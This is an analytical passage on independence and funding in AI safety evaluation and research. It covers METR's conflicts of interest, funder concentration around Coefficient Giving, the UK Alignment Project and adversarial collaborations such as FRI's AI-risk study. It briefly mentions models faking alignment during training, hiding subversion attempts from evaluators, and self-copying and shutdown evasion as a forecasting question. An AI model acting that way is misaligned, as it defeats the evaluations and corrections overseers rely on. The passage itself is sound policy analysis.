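Few people outside the companies know how to do these evaluations. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how a test can go wrong, for example when a model pretends during training to share its developer's aims. A large accounting firm has strict rules on independence but probably few employees who could spot this pretense. If Anthropic had excluded everyone with friends in the industry, it might have had to choose people who could miss it.

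The shortage justifies using METR for now, but METR should still address its conflicts. Gyges suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review them and publish the result. The firm wouldn't need to understand AI to find out which people had lived together. METR could then keep the employees with the closest ties off the relevant team, which would be fairly easy because only six people are involved.

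*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement by METR that it had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, still thinks that talk of auditing is premature, because an auditor needs clear claims to check and agreed ways to check them. Companies rarely make such claims about losing control of AI, and good scores on safety tests may only mean that a model has learned to do well on those tests.

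Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly addresses the first problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to prove or disprove. If a developer claimed that its models had never attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo could disprove this by finding one attempt. If Apollo found none, the claim might be true, or the models might have hidden their attempts too well. Readers would then have to rely on Apollo's judgment of how thoroughly it had searched, so its independence would matter more if it found nothing than if it reported an attempt with evidence.

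### Other ways to choose and pay evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, is a partial solution. The open letter lists early uses, including METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses several companies. METR plans to repeat the assessment regularly, whether or not the companies release new models. A common standard strengthens an evaluator's position in negotiations, because a company can't get better terms from another credible evaluator if they all insist on the same minimum. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends standard terms for this reason.

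A voluntary standard works only as long as evaluators refuse to accept less. Two months after the open letter, OpenAI signed different terms with each of its four assessors. The evaluators may have judged that limited access was better than none, but each one that accepts weaker terms makes it harder for the next to insist on the standard. The standard also comes from evaluators, who gain work and influence if companies adopt it. That is a reason for governments to consult other people before writing it into law, though most of the open letter's conditions would also suit evaluators with no connection to the letter.

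Funding needs a separate solution. A 2025 plan for a shared fund set its income at 0.05% of AI capital spending, such as spending on data centres and chips. Every $100 billion of spending would produce $50 million, enough for ten projects of the size that METR described to its donors. Like a charge on computing power, this would require companies to pay before they had sold much. But an AI company that rents its computers might pay almost nothing, while the company that owns them paid a great deal.

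A shared fund would give evaluators an income that does not depend on pleasing one company or one philanthropist. It could also train new evaluators, which would weaken the argument that only a few people with friends in the industry can do the work. METR, which refuses payments from AI companies, would have to decide whether to accept money from the fund. Pooling the companies' money would remove any single company's influence over a grant, but the companies would still share an interest in lenient evaluators. The fund's managers would therefore need to be independent of the companies, as they are at the Health Effects Institute.

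A law could stop a company from choosing its evaluators or asking them to leave, which neither a standard contract nor a fund would do. It could let a public body assign evaluators, as Gujarat's regulator does with auditors, and allow a company to remove one only for a stated reason that the public body accepts. It could also define conflicts of interest, so that evaluators can't set their own definitions, and include shares, recent jobs, household ties and large amounts of free computing. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, lawmakers could begin by requiring them to disclose these ties and set a later date for excluding people who have them, which would give a fund time to train replacements.

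## Pooled and diversified grants for AI safety research

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides most of the philanthropic money for AI safety research outside the AI companies, so a nonprofit that loses its support may struggle to replace it. By contrast, an evaluator that falls out with one AI company can still study another.

### Who pays for the research

Coefficient mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and works through Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI programme says it committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026.

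*AI safety funder bulletin*, a list on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Coefficient with other funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Jaan Tallinn) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
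| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Others on the list | $19 million | $30 million |

Coefficient's share of the listed money was 72% in 2025, or 70% if its own figure of $351 million is right. The share would fall to 56% in 2026, mainly because Longview, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation would grow. Many of the amounts are guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gave it to another. The list also leaves out governments and the companies' own research.

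*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay, puts Coefficient's share at only 30% to 40% of all funding since 2017, based on a total of about $336 million. Coefficient committed more than that total in 2025 alone, so that share can't describe the field today.

The same essay shows how unstable income from a few large grants can be. Redwood Research reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, and paid its researchers from savings. Its tax filing doesn't name the donors who stopped giving, so the drop may have been a gap between grants rather than a punishment. Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025 (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), and has since recommended more than $70 million over two years.

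Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $52 million of this depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Neither condition concerns its findings. But Coefficient is its only funder at first, so Resolution will depend on Coefficient's support until it finds other funders, as it plans to.

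### Funders' ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who have all funded AI safety research, were also early investors in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*. Bankman-Fried's tie ended after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed and its Anthropic stake was sold for $884 million to help repay customers (Fortune, 2025).

According to *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025), Moskovitz and Tuna have moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. This should stop them from profiting personally. But if the returns eventually pay for grants, the couple will have more to give to causes they care about when Anthropic does well. They also donated $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017.

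Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and now works at Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job at Anthropic has influenced Coefficient's grants. It adds that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence, but doesn't explain the basis for that claim.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". That position may become harder to maintain. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Smith expects the two main channels for new donations from AI wealth to be Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

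Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts criticism of this as fair, but argues that Anthropic would have found other investors, and that the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is probably also when his shares would be worth most.

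TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues the opposite, that if AI shares fall, the money for scrutinising AI companies will shrink just as the case for scrutiny grows. Tallinn's argument holds if shares fall because AI has stalled. If they fall after a serious accident, the models would still be dangerous, so TNW's argument holds instead. Even if Tallinn is right about when the money will arrive, a funder who owns shares loses money when a grantee's report lowers the share price.

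Some campaigners think these ties already affect who gets grants. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of not funding her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer, a publication that Coefficient funds. A refusal is weak evidence of this motive, because Coefficient may think her campaign is ineffective.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that Anthropic's staff could favour the same charities in their donations without anyone telling them to, because they share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company. The essay concedes that Anthropic has thousands of employees with different views, and that drug company staff often donate to groups that criticise the industry.

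SaferAI, which scores companies on their safety practices, offers a partial test of funding bias. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn is its main funder and that an Anthropic researcher advises on its methods. Anthropic consistently ranks first, but SaferAI has downgraded it three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The downgrades make crude favouritism unlikely, but they can't show whether an organisation with different funders would also have ranked Anthropic first.

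### How Coefficient tries to bring in other donors

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it has too much influence. It says it provides "a concentrated share" of the money and asks other donors to correct its blind spots. As an example, it says it was slow to act on the view that technical safety research was becoming more valuable, while a smaller fund was already paying for some of that research.

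Coefficient advises more than 20 large donors and sometimes offers to match what others give. Many of its main grantees want to get less than half of their income from any one source. If a grantee keeps Coefficient's share just under half, each additional dollar from someone else allows Coefficient to add about a dollar.

Matching makes grantees less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna's money, but not necessarily on the judgment of Coefficient's staff. A donor who follows the staff's recommendations will support the kind of work the staff like. Coefficient has also sped up its decisions, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This helps researchers who need money quickly, but leaves fewer people to notice a conflict of interest.

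### The Alignment Project

A government can pool money from donors with different interests and choose which projects to fund itself. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did this in July 2025 when it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund grew from £15 million to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, philanthropists, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

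OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or 21% of the £27 million fund. UK AISI did not state in its announcement how much any other backer gave. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits at the launch. If the £27 million includes all of these credits, OpenAI and AWS together provided 39% of the fund.

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI judged them on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted applicant then spent about four weeks improving the proposal with a "research sponsor". A separate panel assessed the final versions, so the sponsors did not judge work they had helped to write. Sixty projects received grants, about 7.5% of the applications.

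Donors may have more influence over project selection than OpenAI's account suggests. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects the fund could support. This is plausible because OpenAI joined after the fund had set up its process and experts had reviewed many of the proposals. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, written before OpenAI joined, allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decision.

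Anthropic and AWS were backers from the start, so they could have scored proposals from researchers who might criticise them. The guidance does not specify how much a funder's score counts, or whether a low score can block a project. It lets UK AISI and its partners remove applicants who fail background checks. The fund gives donors a role in selection that vehicle makers do not have at the Health Effects Institute, though none of this is evidence that a company used its position to reject a critic. UK AISI could withhold applications from donors until the panel has decided.

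Donors can also restrict how the fund spends their money. Canada's contribution of up to $1 million, for example, is only for Canadian research. This restriction is public and unlikely to affect the findings, but a company could do more harm by reserving its money for topics that suit it.

UK AISI chose the fund's research topics itself and deliberately picked areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated, according to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*. This gives companies less chance to steer the research towards their own interests. But the fund pays for research on reducing the risks from misaligned AI, so it is most useful to people who already think those risks are real. A scientist who wanted to test whether the risks are exaggerated might find it hard to qualify.

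The fund's advisers have conflicts of interest too. Yoshua Bengio advises the fund, and his nonprofit, LawZero, received one of its first grants. UK AISI's announcement names Bengio as LawZero's founder but doesn't mention that he advises the fund. LawZero's website also has a page, *Geoffrey Irving*, that lists UK AISI's then chief scientist without explaining his role at LawZero. UK AISI says the advisers guide the fund's "direction and research focus", so Bengio may have had no part in choosing projects. UK AISI could remove most of the doubt by stating who stood aside from the LawZero decision.

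The fund may also be too small and too short-lived to make researchers much less dependent on Coefficient. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, £27 million is about $36 million, roughly the size of Coefficient's grant to Redwood in November 2025. UK AISI had planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but by August *The Alignment Project* said UK AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who gives up a Coefficient grant for one from the fund can't count on a renewal.

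### FAR.AI and the AI Safety Fund

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, has diversified its funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI says this mix will help it stay independent and survive changes in funding.

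The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supports the AI Safety Fund. Pooling can keep any one member from controlling a grant, but all of them could lose from research that strengthened the case for a strict law. The Alignment Project has some protection against this shared interest because it also takes money from governments and philanthropists.

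FAR.AI can survive without the AI Safety Fund if its other four supporters give enough, but outsiders can't tell whether they do because FAR.AI published only the total. The five sources may not be entirely separate, since Coefficient also funds CSET and some of CSET's support could have come from that money. Transformer reports that FAR.AI has no published policy on donations from employees of frontier AI companies, whereas METR refuses money from company executives.

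### Counting how many funders a researcher really has

A list of names makes funding look more diverse than it is when one funder gives most of the money. The effective number of funders corrects for this. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are each funder's share of the income, then:

effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … )

Suppose a nonprofit gets 60% of its income from a foundation, 20% from a wealthy donor and 20% from a government. The squares of these shares add up to 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44, so the effective number of funders is 1/0.44, or about 2.3. The nonprofit is about as dependent on its three funders as it would be on 2.3 equal ones.

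Suppose the foundation and the wealthy donor both own stock in the same AI company. A damaging report about that company would cost them both money, so it makes sense to count them as one funder with an 80% share. The squared shares now add up to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the effective number of funders falls to about 1.5.

Two funders' interests may also overlap only partly. For each pair, the calculation can add 2*ρs*₁*s*₂ to the sum of squares, where *ρ* is 0 if their interests are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With *ρ* = 0.5 for the foundation and the donor, Halden's effective number is 1.8. Nobody can measure *ρ* precisely, so Halden could publish the range from 1.5 to 2.3 and let readers decide how much the shared investment matters.

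If FAR.AI's five supporters each gave a fifth of the money, its effective number of funders would be 5. If Coefficient gave 80% and the other four gave 5% each, it would be 1.5. Readers would therefore learn much more from the published amounts than from the published names.

The amounts in *AI safety funder bulletin* give an effective number of funders of 1.8 for the whole field in 2025. This falls to 1.6 if Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are counted as one funder because their donors have investments in Anthropic. The estimates for 2026 give 2.6 without that adjustment.

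Part of that increase comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which makes the improvement less reassuring. A researcher with money from both Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation could probably criticise either Anthropic or OpenAI without risking all their funding. But research that lowered the value of every AI company could displease both funders, so they protect that kind of work less than two funders with no stake in the industry would.

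### Whether experts without company money agree

Funding could be highly concentrated and still have little effect on what experts believe. Some who defend AI companies against the charge of exaggerating the risk argue that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. If company money had created the worry, experts who don't receive it should be less concerned.

Company salaries can't be the only reason people take AI risk seriously, because many academics do too. The main evidence is the survey of mostly academic researchers in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported an earlier survey, from 2023, in which 41.2% to 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

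But this doesn't establish that they are equally worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to one version of the question in the 2023 survey was 5%, and the average was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates. Dario Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe at 25%. He was answering a different question, but a typical researcher in 2023 seems to have been much less worried than he is. Company money could still influence how high estimates are, even if it didn't create the concern.

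Experts inside and outside the companies may also agree because they learned from the same people. Amodei once shared a house with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, while he and Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy. Christiano later left OpenAI to start a nonprofit, so he counts as an outside expert, but his opinion is hardly independent of Amodei's. Even if money influenced neither of them, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than if they had reached the same view separately.

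Funders can also influence opinion by paying for training. Coefficient has funded AI safety courses that trained more than 4,500 people, some of whom now work at AI companies, the UN or UK AISI. A graduate who takes a university job may receive no money from a company or a safety donor and still hold opinions that a donor helped to spread. These courses are unlikely to explain the survey results, because most AI researchers who publish at large conferences have probably never taken one.

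Selection is a bigger problem when the outside experts are people who chose to work on AI risk, since someone who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to spend a career on it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a large difference between a self-selected group and researchers. Before an event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50%, ten times the median among researchers in 2023. Worried people were probably more likely to attend, but part of the gap may also be due to the audience answering a slightly different question more than two years later.

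Surveys of AI researchers avoid some of this selection by inviting people who publish on any AI topic, but those who reply may not be typical. Suppose 30% of 10,000 researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If 20% of them reply, compared with 10% of the others, there will be 600 replies from the worried group and 700 from everyone else, so the worried group will make up 46% of respondents instead of 30%. The error could also go the other way, if researchers who are worried about AI are busy and tired of answering questions about it.

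A warning about AI is better evidence of sincerity when the person gave up valuable shares to make it. But journalists report on employees who leave in protest and rarely on those who stay because they think the risk is small, so counting resignations can't show what most employees believe.

A better test would be to ask researchers with similar experience but different funders the same question. Suppose the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 10% among company researchers, 10% among academics with no ties to companies or safety donors, and 40% at nonprofits that rely on safety donors. This would count against the idea that company money inflates estimates. The high figure at the nonprofits could mean that donors influence the staff, or that worried people take jobs there. Surveying people before and after they changed jobs could show which. If the nonprofit staff had already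 given 40% before they were hired, their new salaries could not have caused it.

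## Adversarial collaborations, from psychology to AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together, so it can test the reasoning behind their disagreement. A survey could show that researchers with different funders give different estimates of AI risk, but not which of them reasoned badly. Psychologists have used adversarial collaborations for decades, and in 2023 a research group tried one on AI risk.

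### The procedure

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed the best-known rules. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tried them out and published a revised version:

1. The two sides state their disagreement and ask a colleague they both trust to be the arbiter.
2. They design a first experiment together and look for results that would change their minds at least a little. The arbiter writes down how each side would interpret an unwelcome result.
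3. They accept that the first experiment won't settle the matter, and each side may propose another.
4. The arbiter controls the data, and can publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate.
5. Everyone is an author of the article. Those who still disagree write separate discussions of an agreed length.

The written predictions make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, and the arbiter's control of the data stops either side from suppressing it. Mellers and colleagues called the method new, but apologised in an *Erratum* that November after learning that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had used a similar one in 1988.

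The dispute in 2001 was about Linda, an imaginary philosophy graduate who is outspoken and worries about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people made this mistake because Linda resembles a typical feminist. Ralph Hertwig thought some of them read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone who is one or the other, as in "we invited friends and colleagues".

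Hertwig proposed a clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and predicted that the mistake would disappear, but Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, asked separate groups of students how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description. In the first experiment, the students also estimated how many were high school teachers. The average answer was 25 for bank tellers and 40 for Hertwig's phrase, so the mistake persisted, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then proposed leaving out the question about teachers, and the averages were 21 and 22, as he had predicted. Kahneman proposed adding five other categories, and the mistake came back.

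Neither man had expected the extra categories to matter so much. Each admitted a limit to his claim, but they still disagreed about the explanation. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* later repeated the study with 1,032 people. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* records a mixed outcome. The mistake appeared for Linda, with no support for Hertwig's explanation, but it did not appear for a second character, James.

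### Income and happiness

Kahneman later used the method to resolve a conflict over one of his most quoted findings. In 2010, he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year. They had analysed more than 450,000 responses to a survey with yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had felt a lot of enjoyment. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness kept rising well beyond that income. He had collected 1.7 million ratings from 33,391 employed Americans, who received prompts on their phones to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale.

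*Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) describes how Killingsworth and Kahneman reconciled their findings, with Mellers again acting as the neutral party. Each man accepted that the other had found something real. They suspected that the plateau applied only to an unhappy minority, and looked for it in Killingsworth's data.

They found that happiness levelled off above $100,000 only among roughly the least happy fifth of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, a given percentage rise in income went with less than a fifth as much extra happiness above $100,000 as below it. At the 30th percentile, the gain was almost as large above $100,000 as below. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster with income above $100,000 than below, which neither man had expected.

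Both original studies had missed part of this pattern. Most people with high incomes gave the happiest possible answers to Kahneman and Deaton's questions, so the survey could identify unhappy people but not distinguish happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, which hid the plateau among the least happy people and the acceleration among the happiest.

The result is convincing partly because each man had to accept a mistake in his own paper. But their dispute was unusually easy to resolve. The data already existed, both agreed that Killingsworth had the better measure of happiness, and neither declared a competing interest. Deaton did not take part, and the paper warns readers not to assume that he agrees. The effects are also small, since median happiness at household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 differed by only about five points out of 100.

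### Two theories of consciousness

An adversarial collaboration on consciousness was much larger but settled less. It compared two theories of how brain activity produces experience. Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* describes global neuronal workspace theory, advocated by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, in which a person becomes conscious of something when information about it is available across large parts of the brain. In the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how closely the parts of a network are connected. Its supporters expect the most important network to be at the back of the brain.

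Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers in a group called the Cogitate Consortium. Before collecting data, they published the design, their conflicting predictions and how they would interpret the results. Then 256 people looked at clearly visible images for varying lengths of time while researchers recorded their brain activity in three ways (Ferrante and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*).

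Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the image. Supporters of workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity, partly at the front of the brain, when the image appeared and another when it vanished. The researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation and mostly did not find the second burst. Each side also made some correct predictions. The idw press release *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025) says the results challenge core assumptions of both theories.

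The study contributed to one public concession. In 2023, after the researchers presented early results, the neuroscientist Christof Koch admitted that he had lost a 25-year-old bet with the philosopher David Chalmers that scientists would by then have found how the brain produces consciousness. But the wider dispute became more bitter. That year, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, and PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* calls the period a low point.

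Supporters of a theory of this kind rarely have to give it up when a prediction fails, because they can blame an assumption they added to make the theory testable. The consortium also tested only two theories, while PsyPost's article mentions one list of 22 and another of more than 200. Evidence against one theory is therefore weak evidence for the other. An AI study that paired people who fear extinction with people who dismiss it could have the same problem if it left out experts who think the main danger is something else.

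### How the study of AI risk worked

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, ran its adversarial collaboration on AI in April and May 2023. In a tournament it held in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave a median of 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never heard the best arguments.

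*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) chose 22 people for a longer debate. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields, had all put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and FRI expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended the first candidates, and FRI then searched more widely. Because FRI chose people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups does not show how divided experts are in general.

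The participants forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. For eight weeks they read, debated online and revised their forecasts. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

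| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The debate probably caused even less change than the table shows. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the three thought the EU and the United States would probably adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. About as many sceptics lowered their forecasts as raised them.

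### Why the two groups still disagreed

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the groups still disagreed. At the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other group used. But some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is.

The groups also agreed on more than their forecasts suggest. The median participant in each group saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that, over the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable, compared with 40% for the concerned group. They differed most over timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping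 the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

Many sceptics also thought it would be extremely difficult to kill everyone, including people in remote places. But this explains only part of the gap, because the groups still gave very different answers (1% and 32%) when FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. A reader of FRI's online summary objected that the focus on extinction was misleading because he thought other extremely bad outcomes were much more likely. He had a point, since neither question covered a future in which AI seized power but left most people alive.

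Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to what people count as evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants gave those arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents.

### The questions that might change their minds

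FRI also wanted to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change the participants' forecasts of catastrophe. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas and tested the best ones, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The researchers could then work out the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no, because a consistent forecaster's estimates must satisfy:

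P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no)

The table gives the median answers to six of the questions. Each median may come from a different person, so the rows do not have to satisfy the equation.

| By 2030, will… | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: catastrophe if yes | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown? | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
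| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates of catastrophe? | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers be officially at war for a year? | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to controlling AI's aims? | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| US economic growth average at least 4% a year? | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

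The METR question was the best at narrowing disagreement, and was the most useful crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues work through a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, the sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, the concerned participant, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% and Blake's barely moves, so the gap widens to 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael's falls to 19.4% and the gap narrows to 19.2 points. Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find these abilities and Yael gave 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. Weighted by that probability, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, only one point smaller than before. On the researchers' own logarithmic measure, the question removes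 about 5% of the disagreement.

A larger effect was almost impossible for the sceptics. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The researchers also didn't ask how people would react to several surprising answers together, which might explain more of the disagreement than any single answer.

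Each group would learn most from finding out whether people like themselves had changed their minds. For the sceptics these people were superforecasters, and for the concerned group they were safety researchers. It is reasonable to learn from people whose judgment you trust, but funding bias could also spread this way to experts who receive no money themselves.

### What has happened since

Most of the questions run until 2030, so these can't resolve to "no" yet, and they can resolve to "yes" early only if an event matches their precise wording. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is relevant to the METR question but doesn't settle it, because evaluators would also have to conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown outside a test.

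In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. A Google DeepMind system reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, but the experts were closer. This is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more on the pace of AI, but it is weak evidence about extinction, which also depends on what AI systems try to do and how people respond.

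### Who paid for the study

Open Philanthropy funded the project, including the hourly pay of participants in both groups. Its staff recommended many of the concerned participants and some of the sceptics' reading. The sceptics' main required reading was a series by Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, and one of its experts also answered their questions. Some concerned participants came from Epoch AI, which has the same main donor.

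Although someone who suspects philanthropists of spreading alarm could object to every one of these ties, the results do not suggest that a funder biased the study towards alarm. The sceptics barely changed their views, and the concerned group became less worried. Much of the imbalance also has an innocent explanation, since FRI was answering critics who thought the sceptics had not heard the case for concern.

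The funder may have had more influence over the question, because the study focused on catastrophic risk, which Open Philanthropy had long paid researchers to work on. FRI gave participants aliases so that they could speak freely, but readers therefore can't compare a person's forecasts with their employer or sources of income. FRI could have published each participant's type of funding without naming them. A later version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

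### A joint statement by rival forecasters

People who disagree about AI can also write down what they agree on, which is much quicker. *AI 2027*, whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024, describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and far surpass humans within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. In November 2025, authors from both sides published a joint statement.

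They agreed that nobody had found a way to make AI reliably pursue its developers' aims, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should be more open about what they are building. They also agreed that AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they still disagreed about whether it would.

This agreement is useful because a government can adopt a policy that both sides support without first deciding which side is right. Some of FRI's participants reached a similar view. One sceptic thought the response should be the same whether the chance of most people dying was 1% or 25%.

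However, a joint statement is a much weaker check on bias than an adversarial collaboration, because it has no arbiter and nobody has to commit to a test that could prove them wrong. The authors can leave out whatever they can't agree on, including the claims that matter most to their funders. Agreement between rivals makes it less likely that one side's money explains a shared recommendation, but only if the two sides depend on different funders.

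### What the method can reveal about funding bias

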